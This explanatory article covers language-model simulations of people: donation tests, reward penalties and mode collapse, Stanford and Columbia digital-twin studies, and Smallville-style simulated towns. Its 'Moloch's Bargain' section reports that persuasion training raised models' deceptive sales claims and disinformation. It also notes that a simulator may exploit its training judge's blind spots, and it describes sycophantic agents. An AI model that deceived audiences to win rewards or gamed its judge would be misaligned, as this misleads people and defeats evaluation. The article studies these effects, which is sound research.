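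The researchers compared the simulated donations with those in 200 real conversations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, at any amount, between the shares of simulated and real people who gave that amount or less. The last column gives the average difference between the simulated and the real donation in the same conversation.

| Simulated person | Distance between distributions | Error per conversation |
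|---|---|---|
| One reply at a time | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| List of replies without probabilities | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| Verbalized Sampling, pick weighted by stated probability | 0.246 | 0.628 |
| Verbalized Sampling, pick at random | 0.198 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 739 real conversations | 0.119 | 0.608 |

(The averages for the prompted models leave out two of the nine models tested. With those included, the distance falls from 0.42 to 0.21.)

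Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of amounts given closer to the real one for all nine models, and DeepSeek-R1, at 0.114, did slightly better than the fine-tuned model. But the error per conversation hardly changed, so the method was little better at predicting what a particular person would give. The simulated people's language also remained more complex than that of the real participants.

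The probabilities stated in Verbalized Sampling may matter less than its name suggests, since the version that ignored them when picking a reply did best. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on questions with many correct answers, Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for all the answers.

The method may also recover how often people write about something, which can differ from how often it happens. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. If widows sob more often in novels than in life, a model that reproduced the novels' frequencies would still produce too many sobbing widows.

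### When the score rewards something else

A developer may also reward something other than authenticity, such as how long players talk to a character. A reward meant to measure authenticity can still be inaccurate. For example, a consistency score may penalise a withdrawn patient for gradually opening up.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different personas, wrote down their thoughts and chose the one they preferred. The model then learned to reproduce the winning message. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

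The paper's best-known result is that a 6.3 percent gain in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. Both figures are for Llama but come from different versions of the training. With the simpler version, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's in 56.3 percent of comparisons, 6.3 points more than an even split, and deceptive pitches rose by 5.7 percent. With text feedback, the gain was 5.9 points and deceptive pitches rose by 14.0 percent, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of all pitches, or about three more in a thousand. In one deceptive pitch, a trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose description didn't mention silicone.

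GPT-4o checked the messages in all three tasks. These are the shares it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: deceptive claims | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
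| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The share of deceptive or inaccurate outputs rose in most cases, but this was only loosely linked to success. Qwen's deceptive pitches increased by 40 percent although it won hardly any more sales, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

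The election task is the most relevant to simulated people, because the model reads a candidate's biography and writes in the first person as that candidate. Before training, the model presented one candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it presented the same candidate as running against "the radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution. Training rewards statements that win the audience's votes, whether or not the candidate would have made them. El and Zou didn't check the statements against what the candidates actually said, so some of the new rhetoric may have been in character.

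The simulated audience judged persuasiveness quite well. When real people compared sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent). A more accurate judge of persuasiveness would therefore not have made the pitches more honest.

### What the remedies can repair

A stronger penalty limits how far training can move the model in any direction. El and Zou cite research in which such penalties reduced harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models but also lowered performance. The patient's case shows the same trade-off, since raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 restores the anger but brings back some of the cheer. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in planning tasks, where the penalty preserved variety but reduced training accuracy, and was useful only if the starting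 model was already capable.

Changing the form of the penalty can help too. The usual penalty is a backward divergence. A forward penalty grows sharply if the new model stops doing something the old one did. With β = 0.01, the patient would still be angry in 2.9 percent of conversations under the forward penalty, compared with 0.003 percent under the backward one. But the forward penalty also preserves faults, such as misplaced cheer. With β = 0.1, the patient would be angry in about 18 percent of conversations under either penalty, but cheerful in 2.6 percent under the forward penalty and 0.03 percent under the backward one.

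In experiments with maths and programming, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that forward penalties preserved more variety than the usual penalty. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that even with these penalties, the model concentrates on the best option if that option's lead in reward is large compared with β. For the patient at β = 0.01, the combined probability of anger and cheer is at most 5 percent.

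The natural way to check for replies that only the training judge overrates is to use held-out judges, which play no part in training. Wang and colleagues capped their Turing reward and used a held-out judge, but they still warn that a simulator may learn to exploit its training judge's blind spots. Their results also show why it is useful to score real people on the same scale. The held-out judge rated the simulated users' chat messages as more specific to the conversation and the user than the real users' messages, which suggests that the simulator had overdone this specificity.

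A held-out judge that scores one reply at a time won't detect lost variety, though, and may even score the less varied simulation higher. With the rewards from the example, the real patient, resigned five times out of eight and angry three times, would average 0.86, while the simulated patient trained at β = 0.05 would average 0.89. Detecting the fault requires comparing whole distributions of replies.

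Some researchers have therefore changed the reward so that the optimal model gives varied replies. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the starting model seldom gives until all good answers are equally probable. If both resignation and anger count as good, the patient's reward for anger at β = 0.1 rises from 0.8 to 0.951, and each reaction occurs half the time. Equal probabilities suit their tests, which included designing molecules, but people's reactions are not equally common. If a dry joke were one of three good reactions to a fire, a third of the simulated shopkeepers would joke.

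*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. The patient would then be resigned 47 percent of the time, angry 42 percent and cheerful 11 percent. Other methods, listed in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), favour rare but good replies or reward surprise directly. These methods were designed for creative writing and similar tasks, and a reward for surprise could easily make a simulated person too eccentric.

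For a simulated person, the reward would have to lead to the real frequencies. If q(y) is how often the real person shows a reaction, the formula for the optimum can be turned round to give the reward that produces it:

r(y) = β × ln(q(y)/p₀(y)), plus any constant.

Suppose the real patient is resigned 55 percent of the time, angry 40 percent and cheerful 5 percent. At β = 0.1, the rewards would be 0.010, 0.029 and −0.139. Anger gets a higher reward than resignation, although it is less common, because the starting model produces too little of it. A judge that scores how well a reply suits the patient can't produce these rewards, because they depend on how often she reacts in each way and how often the starting model already does.

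Using this reward requires records of real reactions and a reliable way to sort replies into types. A developer who has the records can also fine-tune on them directly, which gave the best average result in the donation test. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary too little and others too much, and that fine-tuning can bring both closer to the target. But if the developer then trains the model further with a judge that grades resignation slightly above anger, angry replies will start to disappear again.

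## Copies of particular people

Researchers can test a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real person, by asking both the same question and comparing their answers, which is impossible with an invented character. This comparison is the hardest test of fidelity, because an answer that many other people would give is still wrong if the real person gave a different one.

### A thousand interviews

The best-known test of digital twins began in 2024 at Stanford, under Joon Sung Park, who had also led the work on Smallville. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an AI interviewed 1,052 people in the United States for two hours each about their lives and opinions. Each twin received the transcript and notes on it that a language model had written in the role of a psychologist, an economist or another expert. Twins and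 participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey of opinions and circumstances, took a personality test and played economic games. Two weeks later, the participants took the tests again. The twins were 85 percent as accurate on the survey as people repeating their own answers, a figure known as normalised accuracy.

In 2026 the team rewrote the study around a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, now give the agreement rates in the middle column for 150 of the survey's questions. The last column divides them by 79.5 percent, the participants' agreement with themselves:

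| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

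A method that uses no information about the individual already gets 75 percent, so 87 percent is less impressive than it sounds. A fairer measure is how much the extra data closes the gap between the demographic twin and the person. The interview closes 47 percent of it, and the interview and survey answers together close 65 percent. The twins with a short paragraph did no better than giving everyone the most common answer, although most simulated people have a persona of about that length.

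Normalised accuracy can exceed 100 percent. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. If asked twice, she will give the same answer both times 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always gives her usual answer will agree with her 90 percent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 110 percent (90/82). When asked the same survey questions twice, the Stanford twins with interviews repeated 96 percent of their answers, while the people they were modelled on repeated 80 percent.

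The interviews helped mainly because of the facts they contained. They contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and enough evidence to infer it for about four in ten. For example, if a participant is a full-time student, one can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed the participants' own way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent.

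In the economic games, where participants could win real money, the interviews didn't make the twins more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices were off by an average of 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.28 with the interview. Guessing the average choice for every person is also off by 0.28. When people played the games again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

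### Nineteen new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University tested digital twins on questions that were new to both the twins and the people they copied. They started with a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. To make each twin, they put all of one person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt. They then invited the panel back for 19 new studies, in which 1,784 people took part, and asked each twin the same questions as its original. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

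Accuracy here means 1 minus the difference between the two answers, divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's.

| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.629 | 0.001 |
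| GPT-4.1 with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with all 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between twins given 14 facts and twins given 500 answers could easily be chance. An accuracy of 0.75 is also not hard to reach. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a twin that answered 50 every time would be off by 25 on average and score exactly 0.75.

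The 500 answers did raise the correlation, which measures something else. Suppose four bakers rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to reopen after a fire:

| Baker | Real answer | Twins that stay near the middle | Twins that are all too hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Second baker | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Third baker | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Fourth baker | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Accuracy | – | 0.83 | 0.83 |
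| Correlation | – | 0 | 1 |

Both sets of twins are off by one point on average. The hopeful twins still rank the bakers in the right order, which would be enough for a bank that wants to know whom to approach first. The twins near the middle don't. The Columbia twins were much closer to the twins near the middle, with a correlation of about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the one between people's height and their intelligence.

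The twins' average answers were also unreliable. They differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers estimated that surveying roughly ten real people would give a similarly accurate average.

### How the twins differ from their originals

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, which they found by exploring the data afterwards. The most general is that the twins aren't individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from those of the people they copied by 0.252 on average, but from the answers GPT-4.1 gave without personal data by only 0.175.

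Any method that gives its best guess will produce some of this sameness. If the available facts only allow a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, the guesses with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. So a developer who rewards each twin for accuracy will get twins that are too alike, even before strong optimisation narrows the range further.

The twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers were only 0.132 away from those of twins that had just the 14 demographic facts, although they had hundreds of other answers to draw on. In a study of surcharges, the twins of liberals supported regulation more strongly than real liberals did. (The distances alone are weaker evidence than they look. People's answers contain chance variation that no twin can match, so two twins from the same model will tend to be closer to each other than to a person.)

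Accuracy was uneven across groups, too. The twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

A fourth distortion is that some of the twins' opinions seem to come from the model. The twins trusted other people more than their originals did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, accepted hiring by algorithm more easily and found online targeting less intrusive. These are roughly the views one would expect from the assistant persona, and Peng and colleagues name training on human feedback as one possible source.

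Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. They answered questions about fees in the marketplace far more accurately than people did. The human participants also showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular, but the twins did not.

The exceptions suggest that this isn't simply superior reasoning. People often stick with whatever option they get automatically, which is called the default effect. In a new experiment about green electricity, the participants showed this effect but their twins didn't. Only the twins showed it in a famous experiment about organ donation, and they showed it strongly, probably because GPT-4.1's training data included descriptions of that experiment. A twin may therefore react irrationally when the literature has made that reaction well known, regardless of how the person it copies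 would react.

In one of the studies, participants spent two minutes writing about either a time they felt grateful or their morning routine, then rated their feelings on a 7-point scale. Writing about gratitude raised the ratings by 0.81 points among people and 1.33 among twins. In a similar exercise about losing control of a situation, the effect was 0.32 points for people and 1.00 for twins. The twins overreacted even though they had plenty of information about their originals' personalities.

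### Centaur and other base models

Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers. None did better overall than the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its random variation set to zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232.

Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The twins based on it did worse than those based on GPT, although one would expect such a model to be less rational and less like an assistant. Peng and colleagues suggest that the older Llama model, the format of their prompts or the unfamiliar tasks could explain this, but they didn't investigate further. The result is little evidence about fine-tuning on human behaviour in general, but it does show that learning how people choose in many experiments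 doesn't automatically help a model play a particular person in a new one.

Much of the difficulty may lie in the data. The researchers gave the same 500 answers to XGBoost, a conventional prediction program, and trained it separately for each outcome on other participants' answers to that question. Even with training data from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had not been given anyone's answers to the new questions, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. By that standard, they made fairly good use of the 500 answers, which contained little information about how a person would respond.

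### Why Stanford and Columbia disagree

The two studies' results look further apart than they are, partly because the studies measure success differently. Before the 19 new studies, a first test of the Columbia panel's twins used questions held back from the original survey. The twins' accuracy was 72 percent, or 88 percent after dividing by people's own consistency, so they were also a success by the Stanford measure. That test didn't include twins with only demographic facts, so it couldn't show how little the rest of the data might be adding.

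The correlations measure different things as well. Peng and colleagues check, for each question, whether the twins put people in the right order. The Stanford study compares, for each person, the twin's scores across several measures with the person's own. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, for instance, a twin with an average personality will get a good correlation for nearly everyone. In the 2026 version, twins with only demographic facts reached 0.73, though their errors were as large as those from giving every participant the average scores. The interview and survey answers raised the correlation to 0.86 and reduced the errors.

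The tasks differed too. The General Social Survey covers religion, work, family and long-held political views, which come up naturally when people tell their life story, while most of Columbia's questions concerned an unfamiliar article, product or job. Stanford's use of interviews and Columbia's use of questionnaires probably mattered little, because in the Stanford data, survey answers alone predicted other survey answers about as well as the interviews did (69.3 and 69.4 percent).

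Peng and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that the Stanford interviews may have already covered the test questions. They couldn't check this because the transcripts aren't public. Park and colleagues reply that they compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. This rules out survey questions that merely repeat interview questions, but the interviews still revealed some of the answers to the remaining questions.

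The 2026 version is also a reply to the claim that twins are distorted. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, several of them taken from the Columbia study, and compared twins that had demographic facts with twins that had the interview and survey answers. These are four of the eight:

| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
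| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Over-rational choices in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

For seven of the eight, the richer data closed 46 to 64 percent of the gap between the demographic twins and people. It also made the twins agree more often with the person they copied than with a model given no personal data. Twins with demographic facts gave the same answer as that model 75 percent of the time and the same answer as the person 61 percent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, these figures were 64 and 73 percent.

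Park and colleagues improved the results further by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. Its answers then matched those of new people 75.2 percent of the time, up from 69.0 percent before this training, and it closed a median of 69 percent of the gaps. When they trained it with demographic facts instead of the interviews and surveys, its answers matched only 62.2 percent of the time. Training on people's answers was therefore far more useful when the model also had detailed information about each person.

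This answers part of the criticism, because detailed data can make a twin much more like its original, at least on questions close to what the data cover. But the added detail didn't reduce over-rational play in the games. Fine-tuning replaced that error with another, as the fine-tuned model gave the same answer for nearly everyone and contributed too generously. The games are the part of the Stanford study most like Columbia's experiments, and there the two teams agree that knowing more about a person barely helps. The best way to settle the remaining disagreement would be to run the interview-based twins through the 19 Columbia studies, which nobody has done yet.

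Both sides had a stake in the wording, but only the Stanford researchers had a financial one. Three of them founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They disclose this and state that the original design and analyses came before the company, though the revisions came after it.

### From opinions to new circumstances

*HugAgent* (2025), which tests how well models infer a person's beliefs and predict how they change, gives both kinds of task to twins of the same people. According to *麻省理工：靠访谈让AI模拟真人，这条路能走多远？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, 54 people rated their support for universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing, and how much various reasons mattered to them. They then rated both again under new conditions, for example if denser housing lowered local rents by 10 to 15 percent. A chatbot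 also interviewed each person and followed up on whatever seemed unclear or contradictory.

The models received the interview and some background on the person. The best method predicted current beliefs the person hadn't stated with 77.56 percent accuracy. When some of the participants answered again two weeks later, they agreed with their earlier answers 84.84 percent of the time. In the new situations, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right only 68.61 percent of the time, although people's agreement with themselves was similar, at 85.66 percent. Dividing accuracy by self-agreement, as in the Stanford study, gives 91 percent for current beliefs and 80 percent for new situations.

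The interview still raised GPT-4o's accuracy in new situations from 39.83 percent to 63.11 percent. When the researchers swapped in somebody else's interview, accuracy fell to 39.30 percent, so the model was using information about the individual.

As the researchers gave Qwen2.5 32B longer portions of the interview, its accuracy on current beliefs rose from 68.84 to 77.17 percent, but its accuracy in new situations fell from 61.79 to 58.96 percent. With only 54 people, a decline that small may be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

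On healthcare, when GPT-4o predicted that someone's view would change, it got the direction right 88.89 percent of the time, but it was right only 49.36 percent of the time about whether the view would change at all. The missing information may be how much it takes to change a person's mind. An interview can easily reveal that a person worries about costs, but not how large a saving would win them over, and the person may not know either until somebody offers one. These were still hypothetical questions about policy, with time to think and nothing at stake. A twin of a real baker could probably predict that a fire would make her more inclined to retire, but GPT-4o did poorly on questions like whether she would actually give up the shop.

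## Many simulated people in one world

Researchers build simulated towns to study how news, habits and opinions spread. Unlike a digital twin answering a survey question, a resident of such a town may be heard by others, who can remember what was said and pass it on. If a simulated Marta tells a customer that she wants to sell the bakery, the customer may tell the mayor, and the whole town may be discussing it by evening. Even if each resident seems plausible alone, the town as a whole may behave unlike any real town.

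### Two days in Smallville

The best-known simulated town is Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023 with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Its 25 residents lived through two days of game time, which took several days to compute and cost thousands of dollars. For each resident, the software repeats a loop:

1. It adds whatever the resident can see to their memory.
2. It retrieves the memories that matter most at that moment.
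3. The language model decides whether the resident should carry on with their plan or react to what they have seen.
4. If the resident reacts, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. If the reaction is to talk to somebody, the model writes the conversation line by line, using each speaker's own memories of the other.

The plan is needed to keep the day coherent. When the model chose only the next action each time, a simulated student called Klaus ate lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1. The model therefore outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and finally into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes.

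Residents also form general ideas about themselves and others, which Park and colleagues call reflections. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model takes the latest 100 memories and generates three questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and writes conclusions, citing the memories that support them. The conclusions join the other memories, so later reflections can build on them. Without reflections, Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

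To see whether news would spread, the researchers gave one resident, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café, and another, Sam, the intention to run for mayor. Two days later, 13 of the 25 residents knew about the party and 8 knew about Sam's candidacy. Of the 12 who had heard about the party from others, 5 came, 3 said they were busy, and 4 said they were interested but had never planned to go.

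Of the 300 possible pairs of residents, the share who knew of each other rose from 17 to 74 percent. Park and colleagues present this as evidence that the residents formed relationships. It may also mean that the residents were too sociable, since few people get to know most of the strangers around them in two days, but the study had no real town for comparison.

### How believable the residents were

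After the two days, the researchers interviewed the residents about themselves and about their memories, plans, reactions to events such as a burning breakfast, and views of other people. They asked 100 participants to watch a replay of one resident's life and rank five answers to each question by believability. Four answers came from versions of the software with different amounts of access to the resident's memory, and a crowdworker wrote the fifth in the resident's voice.

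The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that rates players of video games. If two versions have the same rating, each should win half of the comparisons between them.

| Source of the answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full software | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Without any of the stored memories | 21.21 |

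Park and colleagues put the gap between the best version (the full one) and the worst at eight standard deviations. But TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as more people vote, so this figure makes the gap sound larger than it is. If they used TrueSkill's usual settings, the full version would beat the worst one in about 93 percent of comparisons and would beat the crowdworkers in about 88 percent.

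The crowdworkers were a weak human baseline. Each had watched a replay of an invented life and then answered questions about it, and the difference between their answers and those of the worst version wasn't statistically significant. The ranking shows that memory, planning and reflection make a resident more believable, but not whether the residents behave like real townspeople. Because each resident answered alone, it also reveals little about the town.

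### Bars at lunchtime and a shared bathroom

Residents made some mistakes because the software retrieved only some of their relevant memories. When asked about the party, Tom said he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The software had retrieved his memory of the plan to talk, but not his memory of hearing about the party.

Residents also added invented details to what they knew. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, evidently because the model associated his name with the 18th-century economist.

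Residents also made mistakes about places. As they discovered more of the town, some began going to the bar for lunch, although the researchers had intended it for evenings. Some walked into shops after closing time. The college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, but residents entered it when it was occupied, presumably because real dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. Park and colleagues suggest describing it as a "one-person bathroom". This would probably work, but a developer would have to anticipate every such misunderstanding.

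The residents were also too polite and cooperative. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended conversations by telling him that it had been good to talk to him, as always. Isabella's neighbours suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely refused, although neither idea suited her. Eventually she said that she was very interested in English literature. Isabella remembered what she had agreed to, so her sycophancy had effects beyond a single conversation and gradually changed her character.

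### Cheaper routines and shorter memories

Later developers tried to make such towns cheaper to run. *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that reuses residents' past actions, so that it doesn't have to ask a language model every morning how somebody brushes their teeth. The software saves each plan with the actions that carried it out and the conditions it needs, such as a free washbasin. When a resident makes a new plan, the software compares its meaning with that of the saved plans. If the similarity to a saved plan is at least 0.97, where 1 means identical, and that plan's conditions hold, the resident repeats the saved actions.

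The researchers also shortened the memories used in conversation. The original software retrieved 30 to 45 events before each reply, totalling about 2,000 tokens. The new version uses a summary of about 100 tokens and a short note on the relationship, such as "acquaintances" and "friendly". Klaus, who liked to talk about his studies, had sometimes mistaken Isabella for a fellow student, but the note helped him keep track of who she was.

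Such shortcuts could also make errors last longer. If the summary wrongly describes Marta as talkative, a customer will bring that impression to every later conversation with her. Reused routines have a different drawback. Yu and colleagues argue that residents can produce only a limited number of behaviours in an unchanging environment, so saved routines could eventually cover everything they do with the objects around them. This reduces the computation needed to run the town, but it also removes ordinary variation, such as a baker sometimes oversleeping.

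### One slip in 2,500 turns

Even very reliable residents will make mistakes if there are enough of them. Suppose 25 residents each speak once per turn for 100 turns, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per turn of a slip, meaning that they say something false or out of character. Over those 2,500 opportunities, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percent, and the average number of slips is 2.5. To keep the chance of any slip below 10 percent, the developer would need residents who slip only about once in 24,000 turns.

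A rate of 0.1 percent is probably too low. When Park and colleagues asked the residents of Smallville which of the others they knew, 6 of 453 answers (1.3 percent) were invented. At that rate, a hundred answers would have about a 74 percent chance of including at least one invented answer.

The calculation assumes that one resident's slip makes another neither more nor less likely. This is doubtful when all the residents run on the same model and share its weaknesses. Suppose that nine simulations out of ten have no slips, but an ambiguous scene description raises the rate to 1 percent in the tenth. The average rate is still 0.1 percent, but only about 10 percent of simulations now contain a slip, and those contain about 25 each. A developer who tests the town only once will probably see no slips.

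Independence also fails if residents believe each other. Imitation learning already suffers from compounding error, in which one person's mistake leads that person to make more. In a town, other residents can repeat the mistake in conversations without the first speaker.

Suppose each false statement leads, on average, to m further false statements by people who heard it. The total, including the 2.5 original slips, is then 2.5/(1 − m) false statements. That is 5 if m is 0.5 and 25 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the mistake can keep spreading until everyone has heard it. Agreeable residents who accept everything they hear make m higher than residents who question it.

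A reward for consistency wouldn't stop an invented fact from spreading. If Isabella tells Tom about the announcement she invented, he stores it as something he heard. When he repeats it, his line fits his persona and his memory, so a judge that compares it with these will pass it. To check that residents hadn't invented their knowledge of the party and the election, Park and colleagues looked for the conversation in which they had heard the news. Tom would pass this check too, because Isabella did tell him.

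How far a false claim spreads depends heavily on how researchers set up the simulation. *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (2025) describes networks of more than a hundred simulated people in which a rumour reached between 0 and 83 percent of them, depending on their connections, personas and the rules for passing it on. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025), simulated people with differing personas passed on news, and once a report had become slightly distorted, their exchanges quickly turned it into something close to propaganda.

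N'yoma Diamond and Soumya Banerjee, of the University of Cambridge, found nearly the opposite in experiments with residents like Smallville's. Rumours hardly spread unless the researchers deliberately encouraged it (*I apologize for my actions*, 2025). This resistance to spreading rumours might be welcome in an assistant, but Diamond and Banerjee conclude that it makes the residents less suitable for studying how information spreads among humans.

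### Hearing too much and reacting too strongly

Diamond and Banerjee also describe two faults that come from how information reaches the residents. In one, which they call "contextual eavesdropping", the software unintentionally gives a resident information that should have stayed private, which changes how the resident behaves.

Smallville's design shows how such a leak could happen. The software stores each resident's current action as a sentence and passes it to anyone nearby. Suppose Marta's sentence is "Marta is counting the till to see whether she can afford to close the bakery." A real customer would see a woman counting coins, but the simulated customer receives the whole sentence and may ask sympathetically when she plans to close. That is a sensible reaction to the text the model was given, so a better model wouldn't help. The developer has to separate what Marta is doing from why,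 and pass on only what she is doing.

The other fault is "behavioural poisoning", in which a resident is so sensitive to certain statements that they greatly change its behaviour. Suppose a customer tells Marta in passing that bakers should always warn people about allergies, and she then brings up allergies in every conversation. The remark has affected her far more than it would affect a real baker. If the town's residents have memories, the software can keep retrieving the remark whenever it rates it as relevant. Marta may also change other bakers by repeating it to them, although Diamond and Banerjee's definition covers only the effect on one resident.

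A short version of their study in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes both faults but does not report how often they occurred. The names are therefore more useful as a guide to what developers should look for than as evidence of how common the faults are.

The same experiments produced behaviour that Diamond and Banerjee consider strikingly human. Some residents lied to get out of conversations. Others who had spread a rumour went to check whether it was true, or apologised and expressed remorse. Such prompt checking and apologising also sounds a good deal like the assistant persona. People do sometimes act this way, but without records of how often real gossips do, it is hard to tell whether the residents show a realistic conscience or a leftover habit of the model.

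Some of the residents' inventions were helpful. If a developer forgets to give a resident a reason for being in the park, the resident may make one up, and the scene becomes more believable. Diamond and Banerjee call these helpful inventions confabulations. The risk is that other residents will treat an invented reason as true, just as they would a harmful slip, and the same experiments don't measure this.

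### How a town comes to agree

The opinions of agreeable residents can gradually converge. Suppose Marta's support for a new car park is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and her neighbour's is 8. Each time they talk, each moves a fifth of the way towards the other's score. After one conversation they are at 3.2 and 6.8, and after five they are less than half a point apart. Their average is still 5, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the change.

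Real people influence one another too, so some convergence is realistic. One of the few direct comparisons of how strongly real and simulated people are influenced comes from OASIS, a simulated social network that Larooij and Törnberg discuss in their review. Its developers used a copy of Reddit to test the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike on a comment leads later readers to rate it the same way. The simulated users showed the effect more strongly than people do. A likely reason is that people are more critical of what others think.

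This result is more informative than finding conformity alone, which several other reviewed studies report as a success. If an early like raises a comment's score slightly among people but greatly among simulated users, a researcher who used the simulation to test a new way of displaying likes would overestimate the effect of the new display.

The residents of a simulated town can also agree without influencing one another much, because they all started from the same model. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this the "illusion of consensus". As an illustration, not an experimental result, they describe a simulated meeting about flood insurance at which rural residents, coastal residents, town planners and poor tenants all end up supporting the same subsidy. Everybody mentions fairness and resilience, but nobody raises the tenants' fear of losing their homes or the cost to local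 taxpayers. They argue that this happens because models trained to predict an enormous variety of text fall back on moderate, socially acceptable answers that fit almost any speaker.

If that is right, more conversation won't bring out the missing disagreement, because none of the residents holds the opposing view firmly enough to defend it. Adding more residents won't help either. A thousand personas on one model may all produce versions of the same compromise, and their agreement would be weak evidence of what a thousand people would decide.

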